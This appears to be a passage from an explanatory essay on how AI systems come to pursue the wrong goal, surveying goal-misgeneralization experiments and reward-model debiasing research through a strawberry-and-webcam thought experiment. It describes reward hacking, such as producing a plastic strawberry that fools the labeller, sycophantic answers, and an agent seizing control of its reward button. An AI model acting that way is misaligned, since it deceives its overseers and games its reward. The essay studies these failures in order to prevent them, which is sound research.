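| Ku's proposal | A complete causal model of the world and its brains, and unlimited computation | The best interpretation of the teachers' brains | Fails if they have a concept of real fruit | Fails | Fails |
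| Difference-making rule | A causal graph, contrasts and a cut-off date | Nobody, since S, I and J all qualify | Fails only if someone chooses S | Fails only if someone chooses S | Fails |

"Fails" means that the trick doesn't achieve the AI's goal, which is the result the teachers want. Most of these entries are inferences from how each approach works, because nobody has run the strawberry test on the approaches themselves.

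The first three approaches do well only when someone has already settled what the goal refers to. They deal mainly with the later problem of keeping an AI from exploiting the gap between that goal and its reward. Ku's proposal is the only other one in the table that tries to derive what the goal refers to instead of asking the designer to specify it.

### Could the rule supply the node?

If we apply the rule to button presses, it eliminates mere correlates of the presses, such as the supermarket bag. But a designer who can draw the graph probably already knows which things are mere correlates, and the strawberry, the image and the judgement all remain as candidates.

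A more promising idea is to apply the rule to what the teachers do when they learn that the world works differently. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses such changes to find decision and utility nodes, which modellers usually assume. It defines agents, roughly, as systems that would act differently if their actions affected the world differently.

In their example, a mouse stands between two squares on slippery ice. It reaches the square it chooses 75% of the time, and there is a 90% chance that the cheese is on the right. Going right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If we make the cheese more likely to be on the left, and the mouse has time to learn this, it starts going left. The mouse counts as an agent because it adapts in this way, unlike a rock that happens to block a pipe, which doesn't move when someone fits a wider pipe.

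We could try something similar with User1. Suppose we tell User1 that the usual supermarket has started selling wax strawberries that look perfect on camera. If User1 starts shopping somewhere else, then what the objects are made of makes a difference to User1's choice, even though it makes none to User2's presses. Suppose we also say that the camera has developed a fault that makes strawberries look blue. If User1 repairs the camera and keeps buying strawberries, the image isn't what User1 cares about. Together, these results would favour S over I, which no record of presses could do.

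Kenton and colleagues use the test to find agents, not the meaning of a label, so this use of it is a reconstruction. But people suit the method well because, as Kenton and colleagues point out, it is easy to tell a person in ordinary language that the consequences of an action have changed. An AI whose training has stopped may be a worse subject, because it may not adapt when told of such a change. In that case, the agent on their definition is the whole training process, not the AI it produced.

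The tests still need a graph with separate variables for fruit and wax, so someone has to think of including wax. User1 might also react to the announcement for another reason, such as wax strawberries costing more. To separate these explanations, we would have to change the price and the material independently.

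## Experiments that vary one cause at a time in training data

Training data can also supply controlled comparisons. Suppose User1 shows pairs of scenes. In a *sensitivity pair*, User1 changes the intended cause and keeps everything else as similar as possible. For example, one scene has a strawberry and the other has an empty pedestal, with the same lamp and the same shopping bag on the table in both. An *indifference pair* keeps the intended cause the same and varies something else, such as a strawberry with the bag and a strawberry without it.

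Such pairs can meet Woodward's test for a cause, which requires an intervention that affects the outcome only through the thing changed. If User1 tosses a coin to decide whether to remove the strawberry, and the presses stop whenever it is gone, then the strawberry is a cause of the presses. If removing the bag changes nothing, that shows only that the bag made no difference on those trials. It might make a difference on others, for example if User2 relies on it when the picture is blurry.

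A sensitivity pair doesn't settle the choice of link, because removing the strawberry also removes the image and the judgement. To separate the strawberry from the image, User1 has to change one and hold the other fixed:

| What User1 changes | What stays the same | Presses | What this shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberry to empty pedestal | Bag, lamp, camera | One, then none | The strawberry, or something it produces, matters |
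| Bag to no bag | Strawberry | One, then one | The bag doesn't matter here |
| Strawberry to red ball | Colour, position | One, then none | Being red isn't enough |
| Clear view to covered camera | Strawberry | One, then none | The image matters |
| Real strawberry to convincing plastic one | Image | One, then one | The strawberry matters only through the image |

The last two rows favour the image over the strawberry. Good experiments on the presses therefore give the wrong answer more clearly, unless someone labels the plastic strawberry as a negative example. (The experiments below are about how goals and rewards generalise, and applying them to the difference-making rule is a reconstruction.)

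### A coin at the end of the level

The best-known experiment of this sort uses CoinRun, a video game, so the reward is correct by construction. An agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021) trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. After training, they moved the coin, and the agents generally ran past it to the end of the level.

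In a follow-up, *CoinRun* (2023), a standard agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, while a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. An agent can pick up a coin that happens to lie in its path, and the standard agent's small advantage might only reflect more skill at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels greatly improved what the agents learned, and doing it more often helped further. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment, agents that had seen the coin only in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find it anywhere.

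The same contrasts can test what makes a difference to the agent. These agents have two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates how much reward will follow. Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's estimates at different stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level, and the coin made no discernible difference. When they then let the agent pass through the end wall, it kept running through the wall in all 114 cases, although the critic gave the highest value to the spot just before it.

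The critic had learned to value the wall and the actor had learned to move right, but neither had learned to value the coin. Two parts of one agent can therefore have different goals after the same training, which is awkward for any rule that assigns one referent to "the agent's goal".

### How many contrasts does an agent need?

The share in CoinRun doesn't apply to other games. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three mazes in which a mouse can learn the wrong goal. They varied the share of *distinguishing levels*, in which pursuing the wrong goal earns less reward, from 0.001% to 10%.

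| Maze | Intended goal | Rival goal | Share needed with ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese usually in the corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the corner | About 10% |
| Cheese usually on a dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and chests | Open chests | Collect keys | About 10% |

A few contrasts may not be enough to rule out the wrong goal. If rewards are scaled so that the best possible total in any level is at most 1, an agent that pursues the wrong goal loses nothing on the ordinary levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level. Its average loss is therefore at most α, the share of distinguishing levels in training. Real training stops within some margin ε of the best possible average, so if α is no larger than ε, it can stop with the wrong goal in place. For example, if 1% of levels are distinguishing and training gets within 2% of the best average,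 the trained agent may still not pursue the cheese.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues use an adversary to pick the training levels as a remedy. It searches for levels with high *regret*, which is the difference between the highest average reward possible in a level and the agent's average reward there. If the mouse runs to the corner while the cheese is elsewhere, its regret is high, so the adversary gives it more levels like that, and nobody has to specify the wrong goal.

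In the corner maze, every version of this method worked when 1% of the levels were distinguishing levels. The strongest version worked in all three mazes at every nonzero share tested, but it calculated the maximum reward exactly, which is rarely possible outside a small maze. When the same adversary estimated regret from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than ordinary training on keys and chests.

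An automatic search for contrasts is the most useful idea in these experiments for anyone who can't list the rivals in advance. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is reliable in the distinguishing levels, and in the strawberry case it isn't. An AI that puts out a convincing plastic strawberry gets its press, the most it could have got, so its regret is zero and the adversary would gain nothing by showing that scene again.

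### What a learner attaches to when nothing separates the rivals

If the training data don't separate two goals, the learner's inductive bias determines which one it learns, and the result can be hard to predict. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 298 agents to find objects such as red crosses or black rings in mazes and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. In this much larger experiment, shape usually mattered more than colour.

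The order of training also mattered. Some agents learned to find one object in a first stage of training and another in a second. If the objects shared a feature, the agents came to value that feature more, and the new feature less, than they would have otherwise. For example, an agent that already pursues crosses has little need to learn about black when black crosses start to bring the reward. A second stage of training may therefore do little to correct a goal if pursuing the old goal still earns the reward.

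Brown and Young describe these effects with a simple model. Write an object's features as a list of ones and zeros, and let M be a table of how strongly training on one feature affects the value of each feature. If an agent starts with no preferences and learns to give object a the value v, then the value it gives object b is approximately

v × (b · Ma) / (a · Ma)

Suppose shape has a weight of 3, colour has a weight of 1 and neither affects the other. After training on a red cross, the agent gives a black cross three quarters of the red cross's value and a red ring one quarter. An object with all the same features gets the full value, so an agent trained on a real strawberry would value a plastic one equally if the two differed only in features the agent doesn't represent.

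The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has a more general claim about what agents attach to. Many agents learn by *temporal-difference learning*, which adjusts the value of each moment towards

reward received + γ × (value of the next moment)

where γ is a discount slightly below 1. Value therefore spreads backwards from the reward to whatever reliably comes before it. Byrnes argues that agents trained this way tend to want salient things in the world that have immediately preceded the reward, and don't primarily want the reward signal itself.

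In Byrnes's example, an agent gets a reward whenever someone presses a big red button on the wall. It will probably come to want the button pressed, and may seize control of the button. It won't necessarily break open the wall and short the wire behind it, even if it knows all about wiring. If it tried this, its values would change and it would want to do it again. But before trying, it judges the plan by its existing values, and by those values destroying the button is bad.

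One critic replied that this is very delicate. An agent that isn't clever enough will be satisfied with a video of the button, a cleverer one will care about the button, and a still cleverer one will notice the wire and then the circuit it leads to. The critic doubted that anyone could make an agent stop at the right level, and suggested that people care about the real world because evolution did much of the learning for them. Byrnes answered that an agent that keeps learning would soon lose interest in the video, since no reward follows it, and that an agent wouldn't come to want the wire just by understanding it, as people don't get hooked on a drug just by understanding how it works. Byrnes thinks a plan for giving an agent the right goal probably exists, but doesn't claim to have one.

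Byrnes seems right that understanding a shortcut doesn't automatically make an agent want it. But even if the agent stops where Byrnes expects, that may not be where the teachers want it to stop. The last salient event before the reward might be the button press or, if the AI sees only the webcam's picture, the appearance of something strawberry-like. CoinRun shows how little control a designer has over what is salient, because the coin and the wall were both there just before every reward, and the critic valued the wall.

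An agent attached to an earlier event may also never move on to the later one. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) discusses a 2018 experiment in which Ibarz and colleagues trained agents on Atari games with learned reward functions. In one game, the agent must climb a ladder to get a key. The learned function gave reward at the top of the ladder, although the real reward came later, so the agent stayed on the top rung indefinitely. The equivalent in the strawberry example would be an AI that keeps carrying fruit towards the pedestal and never puts it down.

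### Learning a reward from preferences

In these games, except for the learned Atari rewards, a program supplied the correct reward. When people supply the feedback, a system usually has to learn the reward too, and it can pick the wrong cause in doing so. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) studied this with three simulated robot tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They generated 52,326 comparisons between pairs of attempts, using a known true reward to decide which attempt was better. A network learned a reward function from the comparisons, and a robot learned to maximise it.

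| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new comparisons | Robot's success with learned reward | Robot's success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
| Feed a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The feeding robot shows how an accurate reward can fail this badly. Nearly all the attempts in the data approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the spoon's position along one axis predicted its distance from the mouth well. The learned reward favoured moving further along that axis, and the robot moved the spoon past the mouth towards the back of the patient's head. The reaching robot folded its arm and spun very fast because speed was weakly correlated with success in the data.

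Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds from the network's input helped the reaching robot a lot. It didn't help with feeding, where the misleading feature, distance to the mouth, does affect the reward. So a designer can't fix the problem just by identifying which variables are causes. The data also have to show how the reward depends on them, which for feeding would mean including attempts that go past the mouth.

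### Controlled contrasts for language models

The same problem affects *reward models*, which score the answers of language models. Developers usually train them on pairs of answers in which someone preferred one to the other, so that the scores r satisfy

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If people tend to prefer long or flattering answers, the reward model may learn to reward length or flattery.

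*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) adds contrasting pairs of answers to the training data. Its method, Crome, asks a language model which qualities should matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, and then has it rewrite an answer to be better or worse in one of them. The reward model is trained to prefer the better version. These sensitivity pairs are imperfect because a rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. Such a rewrite fails Woodward's condition if length affects the preference by a separate route.

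Crome's indifference pairs partly make up for this. Crome attaches the same two answers to an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally. Since neither answer helps with that question, the model learns not to reward extra length by itself. An advantage is that nobody has to know in advance that length is the problem.

Srivastava and colleagues started with UltraFeedback, a public set of preferences, and compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons. On RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two answers, one 9-billion-parameter model scored 81.2% with ordinary training, 82.5% with RRM and 87.8% with Crome. On the safety questions, Crome scored 12 percentage points higher than RRM.

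On the harder chat questions, Crome scored about 3 points below RRM in two of the six comparisons. Rewording the test questions and answers without changing their meaning cut Crome's accuracy by 19.8%, only slightly less than RRM's 21.5%. The most important limitation is that a language model chooses which qualities count as causes, so Crome makes no sensitivity pair for any quality the model leaves out.

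Designers can also enforce indifference directly. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, pick an irrelevant feature Z, such as length, and ask for a reward that would stay the same if only Z changed:

r(T(z)) = r(T(z′)) for all values z and z′

T(z) is the question and answer as they would have been if Z had the value z. It is hard to say what a 100-word answer would have been at 50 words, so Wang and colleagues use a weaker requirement, that the model's scores be statistically independent of Z. They add a penalty during training when scores differ between, say, short and long answers.

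In one test, "Yes, you are right." began the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and the rejected answer in the other 20%. After training with an ordinary reward model, the language model gave sycophantic answers to 92.7% of test prompts. The penalty reduced this to 62.6%. A *conditional* version, which applies the penalty separately to preferred and rejected answers, reduced it to 19.8%.

The supermarket bag shows why the conditional penalty might work better. Suppose half the trials have a strawberry, and the bag is there on 90% of trials with a strawberry and 10% of those without. A reward that is always 1 with a strawberry and 0 without one ignores the bag, but it still averages 0.9 when the bag is there and 0.1 when it isn't. The ordinary penalty applies to this difference, but the conditional penalty doesn't, because the bag makes no difference to the reward among trials with a strawberry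 or among trials without one.

On film reviews where the irrelevant feature was a mention of music, the conditional version of the penalty removed most of the bias, but accuracy fell from 74% to 56%. The ordinary penalty raised accuracy to 88% but left most of the bias in place.

Wang and colleagues say their method learns "true" causal relationships, and a footnote defines "true" as what the user believes to be true. The method should also be read this way as an account of what the goal refers to, because the user has already decided that flattery isn't part of the goal and the penalty enforces that decision.

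### Reward models in 2026

Newer methods are meant to leave less for the designer to specify. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, collected four answers to each of 20,000 prompts and trained a decoder to reconstruct the prompt from any of them. The style varies among the four answers, so the decoder should rely on what they have in common, much as one infers a common cause when several sensors agree. An answer scores well if the decoder can reconstruct the prompt from it.

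The decoder scored original answers higher than versions with added stylistic changes 87.7% of the time. Using its scores in training raised a reward model's accuracy on RewardBench from 83.2% to 86.8%. But the decoder did no better than chance at telling preferred answers from rejected ones, so it measures relevance rather than quality. It can also score a refusal to answer a harmful question as off-topic. Lu and colleagues therefore ignore the decoder's score when it conflicts too strongly with the human preference.

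*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates causal from non-causal features inside the reward model. On mathematics problems, this made scores much less sensitive to answer length than in the comparison models. Those models markedly favoured shorter answers, whereas the usual concern is a bias towards longer ones, so a designer who only penalised that bias would have missed the problem.

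Another approach is to ask people for their reasons. In *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026), a robot's reward model learns from preferences paired with explanations of which differences between two attempts mattered. The method still benefited from additional data when only a quarter or half of the preferences had reasons. Models trained without reasons soon stopped improving, because more examples of the same kind reinforced their reliance on misleading features. In the strawberry case, a thousand more trials with the bag on the table won't teach the AI to ignore the bag. User2 could instead say that she pressed because of the fruit, although she would give the same reason for a plastic strawberry.

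Correcting one feature may also shift the problem to another. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) states in its subtitle that "single-axis bias mitigations redirect optimization pressure". The reward model used to train a language model to ignore irrelevant features may also be sensitive to them. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) trains language models to earn similar rewards on pairs of prompts that differ only in something irrelevant. It notes that existing reward models change their preferences when someone adds "I am a woman." to otherwise identical responses.

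### Lookalikes that the labeller can't detect

A contrast removes a rival only if someone, or some search procedure, varies it. *DynaCF* (2026) shows how easily a test can hide this limit. It measures how much a reward model depends on surface features by rewriting the preferred answer in a different style and comparing the margins:

change = | [r(preferred) − r(rejected)] − [r(rewritten) − r(rejected)] |

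If the original margin is 2 and the new one is −0.5, the change is 2.5 and the model now prefers the rejected answer. But if no valid rewrite is available, the sensitivity score is set to zero, the same score a perfectly stable model would get.

Even a valid contrast doesn't separate a cause from a lookalike that fools User2, because she labels both the same way. None of the experiments above solves this problem.

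User1 could avoid this problem by labelling the plastic strawberry as negative, since User1 bought it and knows it is plastic. Crome similarly labels a rewrite as worse because it requested a worse one. These labels draw on information about how the pair was made, which can include differences a judge would miss.

The learner must also be able to detect the difference. In another of their feeding experiments, Tien and colleagues hid the food from the reward model, although the preferences still depended on it. The robot learned to bring the spoon to the patient's mouth but spilled the food on the way, and its success rate fell from 97% to 4%. A robot with the same limited view but the true reward succeeded 99% of the time, so the robot didn't need to see the food to feed the patient. The reward model did need to see it to learn that it mattered. Similarly, an AI with only a webcam couldn't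 learn to tell plastic strawberries from real ones, even if User1 labelled every one correctly. It would need another measurement, such as weight or smell, though the experiments on measurement tampering show that a detector with several measurements can still miss a good fake.
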